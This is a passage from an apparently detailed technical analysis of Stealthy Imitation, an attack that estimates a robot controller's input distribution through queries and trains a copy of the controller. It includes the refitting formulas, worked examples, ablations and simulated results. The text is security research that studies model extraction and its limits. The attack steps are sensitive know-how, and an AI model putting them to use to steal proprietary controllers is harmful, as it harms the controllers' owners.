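This result does not contradict the 600-guess test. Random actions still produce physically possible states, many of them probably close to the training data, while a guess shifted by several standard deviations on every input consists mostly of impossible states. The number of regions also doesn't measure how sharply the formula changes between them. But the result does suggest that the signal is better for distinguishing states near the training data from distant ones than for finding the operating distribution among the nearby states.

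### When the signal should mislead

The cases below are mostly reasoning from these mechanisms.

A guess that is much too narrow would look easy to approximate, because any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough interval. Rocha and colleagues give the error of a straight line drawn between two points on a curve as about h² times the curvature, divided by 8, where h is the width of the interval. Halving the width of a guess should therefore cut the error of a simple surrogate to about a quarter. If the guess is much too narrow, the signal would then correctly point to a wider one.

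It might not stop at the right width. Far from the data, the target's action may be −1 on one side of a boundary and 1 on the other. A surrogate that puts the boundary slightly in the wrong place is off by 2 on some queries, each with a loss of 1.5. If this happens on 1% of queries, the average loss is 0.015, the same as from an error of 0.17 on every query. An overly wide guess could therefore produce as high a loss as a correct one.

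**A controller can be simple where it operates.** Walking does not always require complicated behaviour. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht trained controllers whose actions were a linear function of the state. These controllers learned standard simulated locomotion tasks as efficiently as the best methods of the time. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that these controllers needed whitened inputs (rescaled to a common spread).

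If such a controller rarely reaches its action limits in service, it would be linear across its operating distribution and constant far outside it. It would bend only in between, where the actions reach their limits. Those bends would probably be hardest for a surrogate to learn, so the signal would favour guesses that include them, even though the machine seldom operates there. The strong correlations suggest that the three neural-network targets were not like this, but another target could be.

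**Erratic behaviour outside the training data.** The hypothesis holds only if the controller gives simple answers in unfamiliar states. A controller might instead switch to a separate emergency program with many special rules, or its network might react strongly to unfamiliar inputs, as the age-estimating model did. The signal could then move the attacker's guess away from the operating distribution.

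In the extreme case, the target answers unfamiliar queries with random actions drawn evenly between −1 and 1. A surrogate can then do no better than predict 0, which gives an average loss of 1/6, or about 0.17. A surrogate that is off by 0.1 on familiar states has a loss of only 0.005. The noise therefore looks more than 30 times as hard to imitate as the real behaviour, and Zhuang and colleagues use this weakness in their proposed defence.

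**Training on widely varied states.** The mechanisms depend on where the controller was trained, and the Hopper recordings showed that this region can be wider than the one where it operates. Engineers can deliberately widen the training region by randomising starting positions or the machine's properties, so that the controller can handle unexpected conditions.

The signal would then do little to distinguish the operating distribution from the rest of the training region. Suppose it leads the attacker to a guess that is correctly centred but three times too wide on each of 11 independent inputs. The divergence is only 0.65 per input, but about one query in 2,300 drawn from this guess falls within two true standard deviations of the mean on every input, compared with 60% for a correct guess. The attacker would have found where the controller was trained but would still have few examples of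 how it normally behaves.

A controller may clip or rescale its inputs. Clipping replaces any reading beyond a limit with the limit. If a guess is shifted so far that every input lies beyond one of its limits, clipping produces the same state every time, and the controller returns the same action. This helps the attacker because the guess looks very easy.

If a guess is far too wide, clipping turns most readings into either the minimum or the maximum. Hopper's 11 inputs have 2,048 such combinations, and the target's answers to these artificial states may follow no simple pattern. Clipping could therefore make a very wide guess look hard.

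Rescaling each input by a fixed mean and spread causes less trouble, since it only changes the network's units. Rescaling the whole state by its own size is worse for the attacker. A target that applies layer normalisation to its inputs, for example, gives almost the same answer to a state and to one ten times as large. If the attacker's guess is centred on zero, the answers would then contain almost no information about the overall width.

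Angles can create false matches too. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) shows that replacing a number with its sine and cosine puts familiar and distant values on the same circle. A controller that encodes a joint angle this way responds identically after a full turn, so a guess that is off by 2π radians looks as hard as the correct one. A surrogate trained on that guess with the raw angle as input would learn the right actions but associate them with angles that are off by 2π.

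## How is the estimate updated from the controller's answers?

Stealthy Imitation represents the estimate as a separate Gaussian for each input, starting with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For Hopper, this comes to 22 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each input. In each round, the attacker queries the controller on states drawn from the current estimate and trains a surrogate on the answers. The attacker then finds the states where the surrogate's actions are easiest to tell apart from the controller's, and moves the estimate towards them.

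The attacker trains the surrogate to minimise the average cloning loss, L(surrogate's action, target's action), over states drawn from the guess Q, and adjusts Q to maximise the same average. Data-free model extraction uses the same minimax objective with a generator, but the 22 numbers that define Q, unlike a generator, can only shift or stretch the guess as a whole.

### One round of the attack

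The attacker draws states s from the current guess, sends them to the target and stores each one with the target's action a\*. It sends 100,000 states, or 100,000 times the average standard deviation if that average is above 1. It uses some of these pairs for training and the rest for validation.

Next, the attacker trains the surrogate by behavioural cloning, making one pass through the training data. The loss is the same as in the test on 600 guesses. Each round continues training the surrogate from the previous round.

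The attacker then draws states from the same guess, records the surrogate's actions â on them and trains a *discriminator*. This small network takes a state and an action and outputs a number R between 0 and 1. Its loss is

average of −log R(s, â) over the surrogate's pairs + average of −log(1 − R(s, a\*)) over the target's pairs.

Training therefore pushes R towards 1 for the surrogate's actions and towards 0 for the target's. Zhuang credits the idea to generative adversarial imitation learning, an earlier method in which the discriminator's output trains the imitator. In Stealthy Imitation, the surrogate learns by cloning alone, and the discriminator only weights the states.

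The attacker leaves out every pair in which any component of the target's action is exactly −1 or 1. Each remaining validation state gets the weight r = −log R(s, a\*), and the attacker refits the guess:

μ′ = Σ r·s / Σ r

σ′² = Σ r·(s − μ′)² / Σ r

Each state has one weight, which applies to all its inputs. The next round starts from the new means and standard deviations. The attacker has 50 million queries and reserves 1 million for the end. The rest are enough for about 490 rounds if the average standard deviation stays at or below 1, and about 160 if it is 3.

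### An update by hand

Suppose that a controller has one input and the attacker has sampled five states.

| State s | Discriminator's output R | Weight r | r·s | r·(s − 1.10)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.90 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.961 |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.882 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.134 |
| Sum | | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.470 |

The new mean is 3.3/3.0 = 1.10. The new variance is 3.47/3.0 = 1.157, so the standard deviation is about 1.08. With equal weights, the same five states would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the update has moved the guess to the right and narrowed it.

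Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If the surrogate fails equally badly on every state, all the weights are high, but the estimate doesn't change. The change in an input's mean equals the covariance between the weight and that input, divided by the average weight. If the controller ignores one of its sensors, the weights will probably be unrelated to that input, and its estimated mean and spread will stay near 0 and 1, apart from random drift.

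A state that the surrogate imitates perfectly still has a weight of 0.69. No discriminator can separate two identical actions, so the best it can do is output 0.5, and −log 0.5 = 0.69. Where the discriminator clearly separates the target's action and outputs 0.05, the weight is 3.0, only 4.3 times as much. If 1 state in 100 has a weight of 3.0 and the rest have 0.69, the perfectly imitated states hold 96% of the total weight and keep the mean close to where it was.

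The method also seems to depend on the discriminator being imperfect. The target and the surrogate each always give the same action for the same state, so an ideal discriminator could tell them apart wherever their actions differ, and a tiny error would get as much weight as a large one. A small network with little training can't make such fine distinctions, which probably keeps the weights roughly in line with the size of the errors. Zhuang gives 100 training steps per round in one place and 400 in another, both of which are short.

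### Starting far from the truth

A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values averaged, so an input's new mean stays within the range of the sampled states. The largest of 100,000 draws from a standard Gaussian is typically about 4.4, so the first round can't move a mean much beyond 4.4. The same limit applies to the new standard deviation.

Some real values lie well outside that span. HalfCheetah earns about one point per step for each metre per second of forward speed. The target earned 12,035 points in 1,000 steps, so it must have run at about 12 metres per second. The first round would therefore include no state with a realistic speed.

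Even within the span, a distant region has little effect on the guess. The next table covers one input and assumes that the discriminator outputs 0.05 for every state beyond a boundary and 0.5 for every other state. Distances, shifts and widths are in standard deviations of the current guess.

| Distance to the boundary | States beyond it, of 100,000 | Shift of the mean | New width |
|---|---|---|---|
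| 0 | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 15,900 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2,280 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 135 | 0.015 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0004 | 1.001 |

Chance alone moves the mean of 100,000 states by about 0.003, so a boundary four standard deviations away has no detectable effect. At three standard deviations the effect is weak but builds up because the guess also widens. If the calculation is repeated, the mean moves less than a quarter of a standard deviation in the first six rounds and crosses the boundary in the eleventh.

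*Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) describes the same difficulty in general terms: when the sampling distribution barely overlaps the region that matters, only a few samples contribute to the estimate. The overlap may be even smaller with many inputs, because the target's behaviour may become complicated only when several inputs are realistic at once.

A starting guess far from the operating distribution can still succeed if the target becomes steadily harder to imitate closer to that distribution. If the target is equally easy to imitate across the whole starting guess, the weights are equal and the guess drifts at random. The update also fails if the target answers every query with an action at its limit, because pruning then removes every state and the published refitting step has no rule for that case.

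The accuracy of the starting guess, a standard Gaussian, depends on the units of the controller's inputs. A temperature near 300 kelvin is very far from that guess, but if the controller takes readings already rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the guess is nearly right.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011), a theoretical study of searches that repeatedly refit a distribution, recommends starting with a wide distribution. But the number of queries here grows with the width. A starting standard deviation of 100 on every input would use 10 million queries in the first round, nearly all of them wasted.

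In the experiments, the attack recovered from at least one poor starting guess. On HalfCheetah, the average divergence per input rose from 19.6 to 21.4 with a budget of 2 million queries, but fell to 8.8 with 10 million. We can't tell from an average over 17 inputs whether the estimated speed ever came close to 12 metres per second. On the simulated robot arms, Zhuang and colleagues shifted the starting guess only because the standard one happened to be very good already, and they kept the widths correct. It is unknown how far off the starting guess can be before the attack fails, and Zhuang's 2025 dissertation still lists this as future work.

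### Choosing the best round

The refitting rule doesn't guarantee that each round improves the guess. The weights only compare states within one round, so they don't show whether the guess has improved since the last round. The surrogate also retains what it learned in earlier rounds, so states it has already learned lose weight, which could push the guess away from a region that was correct.

The attacker trains another network, the *evaluator*, from scratch in every round. The evaluator has the same architecture as the surrogate and is trained in one pass over at most 100,000 of the round's pairs. Its average error on held-back pairs is the round's score. The attacker keeps the guess with the highest score, on the hypothesis that the target is hardest to imitate where it was trained.

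This selection helps, but it is not always right. When Zhuang and colleagues varied the surrogate's size, the selection kept the attack from ending with a guess that had drifted away, except on Walker2D. In the main experiments on Walker2D, the selected guess had an average divergence of 0.55 with 20 million queries and 0.68 with 35 million. The longer search seems to have found rounds that scored higher but had slightly worse guesses.

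When only the reserved queries are left, the attacker uses them on states from its best guess of the distribution and adds the data from the round that produced that guess. It then trains a surrogate from scratch for up to 2,000 passes, stopping early if 20 passes bring no improvement. With a budget of 50 million queries, this surrogate typically learns from only one or two million pairs, because the other queries were used only to find the distribution.

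Training on so little of the data also saves computing time. The attack took less than two hours on one graphics card, while attacks that used fixed guesses and trained their surrogates on every query took up to 12 hours.

### How the rule relates to the cross-entropy method

The refitting formulas predate the attack and also appear in the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, presents it as a general approach to optimisation and to simulating rare events. The method draws samples from a distribution, scores them, and refits the distribution to the best ones, called the "elite". *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) gives the example of keeping the best 10 of 100 samples. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time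 Planning* (2020) says the standard version uses independent Gaussians, which the attack also uses.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* defines the update as a weighted mean and a weighted variance around the new mean, with equal weights for the elite and zero for all other samples. Stealthy Imitation uses the same formulas with graded weights. In the five-state example, an elite of two would be states 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1.10 and 1.08 under the graded weights.

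The harsher selection suits a search for one best point. *CEoptim* (2015), a software package for the method, runs the search until the distribution has collapsed. An attacker needs the whole operating distribution, so a collapse would ruin the estimate.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* shows that hard selection can also stop a search before it reaches the best point, because the elite's variance shrinks by a constant factor each round when the score rises steadily in one direction. If the elite is the top tenth, each round moves the mean by 1.75 current standard deviations and reduces the standard deviation to 0.41 of its previous value. The whole search can then travel only about three of its starting standard deviations.

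*CEoptim* recommends smoothing, or mixing the old parameters with the new ones, to prevent such early convergence. The attack does not smooth explicitly, but its weight of 0.69 for perfectly imitated states has a similar effect.

A sample's score changes during the attack as the surrogate and the discriminator learn, unlike in ordinary optimisation with the cross-entropy method, where it is fixed. The best region in one round may therefore not be the best in the next.

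The update rule would fail if a high weight r literally meant that a state is more probable in the operating distribution, as Zhuang and colleagues interpret it. The attacker draws states from the guess Q and weights them by r, so the new guess fits the product Q(s)·r(s). If Q were already correct and r were exactly proportional to the true density, this would multiply two identical Gaussians. Their product is only 0.71 times as wide as each of them, so the refit would narrow a correct guess, and further rounds would shrink it towards a single point.

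Importance sampling, the statistical technique from which the cross-entropy method grew, avoids this problem by dividing each weight by the density that produced the sample. The attack does not make this correction, so its estimate can settle only where the weights have no overall trend, either from one side of the guess to the other or from its centre to its edges. This condition may not hold at the true width, which is another reason to use a separate evaluator.

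### Why independent Gaussians did best

Zhuang and colleagues examined 100,000 recorded states from each of Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, and found that the inputs were strongly correlated and their distributions were not Gaussian. They still used independent Gaussians for the attack.

To find out how much this simplification worsens the copy, they fitted several distributions directly to real states and trained a surrogate on queries from each. They tried independent Gaussians and a *full-covariance* Gaussian, which also describes how each pair of inputs varies together. They also tried two *kernel density estimates*, which place a small bump on every recorded state and add the bumps up. One treated the inputs separately and the other jointly. For comparison, they trained a surrogate on the real states. Even the independent Gaussians were good enough to copy the controller successfully.

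The kernel density estimates served only as a reference, because fitting them this way requires recordings that the attacker doesn't have. The attack itself used only the two kinds of Gaussian. The full-covariance version also worked, but its surrogates tended to earn lower returns than those from the other version and varied more over five repetitions.

Zhuang attributes the difference to the number of parameters. A full-covariance Gaussian has 77 parameters instead of 22 on Hopper, and 170 instead of 34 on the tasks with 17 inputs. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* likewise warns that a richer family of distributions needs more samples or smaller steps to avoid concentrating too quickly around a few good samples.

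Sampling error is probably only part of the explanation, since with 100,000 equally weighted states the error in an estimated correlation is only about 0.003. The weights themselves are less reliable, and their errors can distort the guess in more ways when the Gaussian has a full covariance matrix.

Mistaken correlations are also expensive. The table shows the divergence for two inputs when every mean and width is correct.

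| True correlation | Correlation in the guess | KL divergence, two inputs together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 8.5 |

If an attacker ignores a strong correlation, they waste queries on combinations that never occur, but their guess still covers the real states. Assuming a correlation that doesn't exist is worse, because it leaves some real states with almost no queries. An attacker who can't estimate correlations reliably therefore has good reason to assume there are none.

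The reported divergences can't show which family is better. In the main experiments, Zhuang and colleagues calculated them against independent Gaussians fitted to the real states, so correct correlations don't improve an estimate's score. The surrogate's return is the fairer test, and the independent Gaussian family did better on it.

### Removing one component at a time

Zhuang and colleagues also tested four parts of the attack by removing or changing one at a time.

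Without the discriminator, each state was weighted by the surrogate's loss on it, and the divergence fell less efficiently. One likely reason is that raw losses vary far more than the discriminator's weights. An error of 2 has a loss of 1.5, while an error of 0.1 has a loss of 0.005. If 1% of states have the large error and the rest the small one, that 1% gets 75% of the total weight. With discriminator weights of 3.0 and 0.69, it would get 4%. The discriminator also learns patterns across many states, which should make its weights less sensitive to individual misses.

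Pruning extreme actions made the search more stable. It affects both the discriminator's training and the refit. In the refit, a state with an extreme action gets no weight, however badly the surrogate imitates the target there. Pruning therefore moves the guess away from regions where the target's actions are often at their limits. This signal is separate from the difficulty of imitation, so the attack's success isn't evidence for the imitation hypothesis alone.

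When the surrogate trained on a fixed 100,000 pairs per round, whatever the width of the guess, the guess on Hopper shifted in unwanted directions over the rounds and the return ratio fell significantly. A wide guess probably needs more data because an undertrained surrogate makes errors everywhere, including where the target is simple. The weights would then be a poor indication of where the target is complicated.

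The growing budget is a rough remedy, because doubling the width of all 11 inputs doubles the queries but multiplies the volume they have to cover by 2,048. The budget also depends on the inputs' units. If one of the 11 inputs has a standard deviation of 5,000, as a pressure in pascals might, the average standard deviation is at least 450, and a single round takes about 45 million queries.

The evaluator, by contrast, works better with a sample of fixed size. When Zhuang and colleagues also let its training data grow with the width, the evaluator chose worse guesses and the return ratio fell. A network given more data takes more training steps and reaches a lower error, so the evaluator would have scored wide guesses lower simply because it had trained longer on them.

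## How accurate are the updated estimates, and what do they miss?

Zhuang and colleagues ran the full attack on Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using five random seeds and budgets of up to 50 million queries. They scored each estimate against independent Gaussians fitted to 1 million recorded states from the target. The ± figures give the spread over the five runs.

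| Queries, millions | Hopper: divergence | Hopper: return ratio, % | Walker2D: divergence | Walker2D: return ratio, % | HalfCheetah: divergence | HalfCheetah: return ratio, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.68 | 6 | 3.87 | 3 | 19.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.51 ± 0.16 | 55 ± 34 | 4.23 ± 0.18 | 32 ± 26 | 21.44 ± 0.32 | 31 ± 7 |
| 5 | 0.96 ± 0.11 | 98 ± 1 | 3.62 ± 0.53 | 36 ± 23 | 18.07 ± 1.52 | 40 ± 8 |
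| 10 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 96 ± 1 | 1.12 ± 0.31 | 97 ± 1 | 8.83 ± 1.27 | 40 ± 3 |
| 20 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 97 ± 1 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 99 ± 4 | 5.90 ± 1.27 | 50 ± 17 |
| 50 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 97 ± 2 | 0.68 ± 0.16 | 97 ± 6 | 4.74 ± 2.22 | 64 ± 12 |

The surrogate in the first row is presumably untrained, so that row doesn't show how good a copy the starting guess would produce.

On Hopper, the divergence and its spread do not change beyond a budget of 10 million queries, so the evaluator apparently kept the same round in every run. On HalfCheetah, the average divergence was still falling late in the search, from 5.42 at 40 million queries to 4.74 at 45 million, while the spread grew. One run that improved by 3.4 would explain the fall. Zhuang and colleagues describe the search as converging, which fits Hopper better than HalfCheetah.

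On Walker2D and HalfCheetah, the estimate first moved away from the truth. The search had at most ten rounds, because 1 million of the 2 million budget was reserved for the final copy. The evaluator scores the starting guess first and could have kept it, but it selected later guesses that were worse on average. In these early rounds, being harder to imitate did not mean a guess was closer to the truth. Walker2D's starting divergence was well inside the range covered by the test on 600 guesses, but every guess in that test had the correct widths. Wrong widths may therefore explain the evaluator's errors here.

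The HalfCheetah copy is the weakest of the three, but it is still useful. Its return ratio of 64% is about 7,700 points, or an average speed of nearly 8 metres per second compared with the target's 12. The 64% figure is also uncertain. When Zhuang and colleagues compared the attack with and without a defence, the undefended attack scored only 47% on HalfCheetah, compared with 98% on Hopper and 101% on Walker2D.

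Even a good estimate occasionally gave a poor copy. At 25 million queries, Hopper's return ratio dropped to 91 ± 12% although the estimate had not changed. Those numbers are consistent with four copies near 97% and one near 69%.

### Three tasks for a robot arm

Zhuang and colleagues also attacked controllers for the Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm, in a simulator called panda-gym. Independent contributors had trained these controllers with truncated quantile critics and published them on Hugging Face. The MuJoCo targets were trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the attack doesn't depend on a single training algorithm.

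The attack started from a deliberately bad guess, with every mean three standard deviations too high and every width correct. The surrogate made five passes through the data per round instead of one.

Returns on these tasks run from −50 to 0, so dividing the copy's return by the target's would give worse copies higher percentages. A copy that returned −42 against the target's −12 would get 350%. Zhuang and colleagues therefore measured each return as its distance above −50 before dividing, so a copy that returns −50 gets 0% and one that matches the target's return gets 100%.

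They ran the attack twice, holding back either 1 million or 3 million queries for the final copy.

| Task (inputs) | Held back, millions | Divergence at 10 million queries | Divergence at 50 million | Return ratio at 10 million, % | Return ratio at 50 million, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaReach (12) | 1 | 2.23 ± 0.17 | 2.20 ± 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| PandaReach (12) | 3 | 2.05 ± 0.26 | 2.24 ± 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
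| PandaPickAndPlace (25) | 1 | 2.48 ± 0.32 | 2.48 ± 0.32 | 70 ± 7 | 41 ± 11 |
| PandaPickAndPlace (25) | 3 | 1.91 ± 0.03 | 1.91 ± 0.03 | 73 ± 9 | 80 ± 9 |
| PandaSlide (24) | 1 | 1.26 ± 0.06 | 1.05 ± 0.12 | 3 ± 4 | 21 ± 4 |
| PandaSlide (24) | 3 | 1.39 ± 0.00 | 1.30 ± 0.00 | 0 | 23 ± 4 |

The copy was perfect on PandaReach at a divergence of 2.2 but poor on PandaSlide at 1.05. In PandaSlide, the arm pushes an object and then waits for it to slide to the target. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the copy mostly learned to wait, which earns no reward by itself. They don't report the copy's errors on the opening steps separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

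On PandaPickAndPlace, holding back 3 million queries for training instead of 1 million raised the return ratio at the largest budget from 41% to 80%. The extra training data may not explain the whole gain, because the runs with the larger reserve also ended with a closer estimate (1.91 instead of 2.48). The published description does not explain why the estimate was closer. The reserve only determines when the search stops, and a search should do about as well with 47 million queries as with 49 million. Training copies on 1 million and on 3 million queries from the same estimate would separate the effect of the extra data from that of the closer estimate.

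In the runs with the smaller reserve, the return ratio on PandaPickAndPlace fell from 70% to 41% as the total budget grew from 10 to 50 million, although the selected estimate and the amount of data held back were the same. That drop is large for chance alone, even with only five seeds. I would be cautious about any single percentage in this table except PandaReach's.

Stealthy Imitation clearly beat the adapted generator attack on two of the three arm tasks. The comparison arguably put it at a disadvantage, because it was deliberately given a bad starting point.

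### What a divergence of 0.51 means

The reported divergences must be averages over the inputs, since all three arm tasks started at 4.5 whether the controller had 12, 24 or 25 inputs. Averaging makes the divergences look small. With 25 inputs, an average of 4.5 means a total of 25 × 4.5 = 112.5.

The total matters because a query has to be realistic on all inputs at once. The next table shows the totals, calculated by multiplying the reported averages by the number of inputs, for 50 million queries with 1 million held back. Its fourth column shows how far off every mean would have to be, in true standard deviations, to produce the same divergence if all the widths were correct.

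| Task | Total divergence at the start | Total at the end | Equivalent error in every mean | Return ratio, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 29.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 97 |
| Walker2D | 65.8 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 97 |
| HalfCheetah | 332 | 80.6 | 3.1 | 64 |
| PandaReach | 54 | 26.4 | 2.1 | 100 |
| PandaSlide | 108 | 25.2 | 1.4 | 21 |
| PandaPickAndPlace | 112.5 | 62.0 | 2.2 | 41 |

Even the best of these estimates is rough. A total of 5.6 means that a typical Hopper state is about 270 times less probable under the attacker's estimate than under the Gaussian fitted to the recordings (e^5.6 ≈ 270). The search reduced this factor from several trillion. On PandaPickAndPlace, the final factor is about 10²⁷. HalfCheetah's final estimate is slightly worse per input than the deliberately bad guess that Zhuang and colleagues used for the arms.

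The totals also change the comparison between PandaReach and PandaSlide. The PandaSlide estimate looks twice as good per input, but in total the two estimates are almost equally far off, at 25.2 and 26.4. One copy was still perfect and the other nearly worthless, so the difference between the copies must come mostly from the tasks, or from errors that the divergence doesn't measure.

The total doesn't determine how many of the attacker's queries are realistic. Hopper's 0.51 per input could result from every mean being off by one standard deviation, or from every width being about 2.5 times too large. If the inputs are independent, about 15% of queries fall within two true standard deviations of the true mean on all 11 inputs in the first case, but only about 0.2% in the second. Zhuang and colleagues don't report the means and widths separately. If the error is in the widths, the surrogate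 would have learned Hopper's gait from a few thousand realistic states plus whatever it could infer from nearby states, which is possible if the controller is smooth enough.

### Close estimates and good copies

Zhuang and colleagues conclude from the variation between their runs that a reliable estimate is crucial for a good copy. Their Walker2D results strongly support this. Between 5 and 10 million queries, the divergence fell from 3.62 to 1.12 and the return ratio rose from 36% to 97%. But on HalfCheetah, the divergence halved over the same interval while the return ratio stayed at 40%. On Hopper, the return ratio was already 98% at a divergence of 0.96, and it did not rise when the divergence fell to 0.51.

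An estimate probably has to reach a certain accuracy for the task, beyond which further improvement helps little. The accuracy needed seems to vary widely between tasks. PandaReach only requires moving the arm to a target, and a surrogate may be able to extrapolate such a simple behaviour from states that are well off-centre. The HalfCheetah surrogate may never have received enough examples at full speed. Small errors that compound over a run add to the variation.

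PandaSlide shows a problem that a lower divergence might not solve. Suppose an arm waits during 90% of its steps and acts during 10%. On each of five inputs, the waiting states are centred on 0 and the acting states on 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian that matches the overall mean and variance of each input then has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.8.

About 8% of the real states lie within two standard deviations of the acting centre on all five inputs. Only about 4 in a million queries drawn from independent Gaussians do, because each input has to land in the acting range independently of the others. An attacker who sets aside 1 million queries would get about four examples of the only behaviour that earns a reward.

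The reported divergence for this estimate would be zero, because the Gaussians used for scoring have the same mean and width on every input. An estimate can therefore score perfectly and still miss the states that determine the return.

The same thing happens when a machine works in two separate postures. If the postures differ on five inputs, independent Gaussians spread the queries over 32 combinations of high and low values, but the machine uses only two of them. The centre of the estimate lies between the postures, where the machine may never operate.

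A mixture of two Gaussians could represent both examples. For PandaSlide's 24 inputs, it would need 97 parameters, compared with 48 for independent Gaussians and 324 for a full-covariance Gaussian. Zhuang and colleagues did not try a mixture in the attack. Fitting the mixture would also require a signal strong enough to find the second group of states, but a rare group contributes little to the average error the evaluator uses to choose a round.

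### Limits of the tests

The Panda arms were simulated, although the paper's section on them has "real-world" in its title. The targets were realistic in that outsiders had trained them. Zhuang likewise writes in his dissertation of validating the attack across industrial control and robotic systems, but all its controller experiments ran in simulation.

Physical hardware could make the number of queries a bigger obstacle. Simulated Hopper takes one reading every 0.008 seconds. A controller that answered only at that pace would need about 22 hours for 10 million queries and 4.6 days for 50 million. An attacker who can query the network separately from the machine would wait much less, but Zhuang says reliable imitation still takes many queries.

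In the arm experiments, the search also started with the true widths, so the attacker already had half of what it needed to estimate. HalfCheetah is a better test of a bad initial estimate with unknown widths. The estimate improved a great deal in that test but remained poor.

Finally, the experiments on the robot arms lack a control that would show how much the search contributed. PandaReach's surrogate was perfect at a divergence of 2.2, but Zhuang and colleagues don't report how well a surrogate would do if it were trained on the same number of queries from the starting guess. If the task is simple enough, that surrogate might also do well.

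### Work since 2024

Stealthy Imitation appears to have no independent replication, published criticism or direct successor from 2025 or 2026. The results above therefore come only from one group's experiments with six simulated tasks.

Zhuang's dissertation reprints the controller results and adds no new ones. It proposes active sampling and queries that adapt to the target to make the attack more efficient, before turning to other kinds of model. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, summarises the attack and describes research on extracting such controllers as still limited.

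Zhuang and colleagues suggested extending their method to other models that take feature vectors, where an outsider also doesn't know the input ranges. The closest recent work, *TabKD* (2026), addresses models of tabular data rather than controllers, but the columns differ in kind and scale much as a controller's sensors do. It criticises an earlier extraction method for not covering combinations of features systematically, so that its queries collapse onto a few patterns when there are many columns. Independent Gaussians instead spread queries over combinations that never occur. In both cases, getting each input right separately is not enough.

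## How can the distribution be learned by watching or simulating?

An attacker who can record a controller at work has much less to guess. Every recorded state is a sample from the operating distribution, so the recordings have the right centre and spread and contain only combinations of inputs that occur in operation. If an input is Gaussian and the attacker fits a Gaussian to n independent recorded values, the expected KL divergence is about 1/n, or about 0.01 for a hundred values. Stealthy Imitation only reached 0.51 per input on Hopper, after 10 million queries.

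Recorded states are not independent, though. Hopper's are 0.008 seconds apart, so each is almost the same as the one before, and a run of 1,000 states gives only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Even so, finding out where a controller operates should take much less effort with recordings than with queries. Recordings are less useful for finding out what the controller does in situations the attacker hasn't seen.

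### What a recording leaves out

Fan and colleagues give their attacker 20 recorded runs. If a walking machine stumbles in 1 run out of 100, an attacker with that many runs has an 82% chance of never seeing a stumble. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs.

A good controller also rarely enters states it has to recover from, so the recordings contain few examples of the recoveries that an imperfect surrogate needs. An attacker who only watches can't query the target to get more examples.

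Some inputs may be missing, as they are for Saleh and colleagues' attacker at the traffic junction. A recording also describes only the conditions when it was made, so if the owner retrains the controller, or the machine wears out or carries a new load, the operating distribution changes and the attacker needs new recordings.

### Updating without a bell curve

An attacker can use the recorded states as its estimate of the distribution. This *empirical distribution* gives each of n recorded states a probability of 1/n, and it improves with every new observation. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who uses this method against an online learner, a model that adjusts its parameters after each data item, rather than against a controller. The attacker knows the learner's update rule but not the distribution of the items. It sees each item before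 the learner does and can alter it, subject to a penalty.

At each step, the attacker adds the latest item to its empirical distribution and draws a possible future sequence from that distribution. It plans the best alterations for that sequence, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next item arrives.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the cost of a wrong estimate. Let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, C the highest possible cost of one step, and γ the factor by which future costs are discounted per step. An attacker who plans on the estimate then pays at most

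γCε / (1 − γ)²

more than one who plans on the true distribution. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this comes to 9,900Cε. No plan can cost more than 100C in total, so the bound is only informative if ε is below about 0.01. For data with 1,000 possible values, their theorem would guarantee that (with 95% confidence) only after about 14 million observations.

In practice, the attacker needed far fewer. In a synthetic test over 500 steps, one planning method had a cost of 1,265, compared with 1,256 for an attacker who knew all future items and 3,643 for no attack. With 1,000 items observed in advance, the same method matched the attacker who knew all future items on seven of ten tasks with real data. On the other three, Zhang and colleagues had shortened its planning horizon to save computing time.

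This result doesn't carry over directly to controllers. The learner's data items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whatever the attacker does, but a controller's states depend on its earlier actions, so an attacker who interferes changes the distribution they are trying to estimate.

Continuous states cause another problem because a new state almost never equals a recorded one. The empirical distribution therefore gives it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. A kernel density estimate avoids this, but it improves slowly as states are added. Zhang and colleagues cite an error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(d + 2s)), where n is the number of states, d is the number of inputs and s depends on how smooth the density is. For Hopper's 11 inputs and s = 2, halving the error takes about 180 times as many states, compared with 4 times as many for fitting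 a bell curve if the states follow one. An attacker who mainly wants a copy of the controller can skip the density estimate and train the surrogate directly on the recordings.

### Copying from recordings

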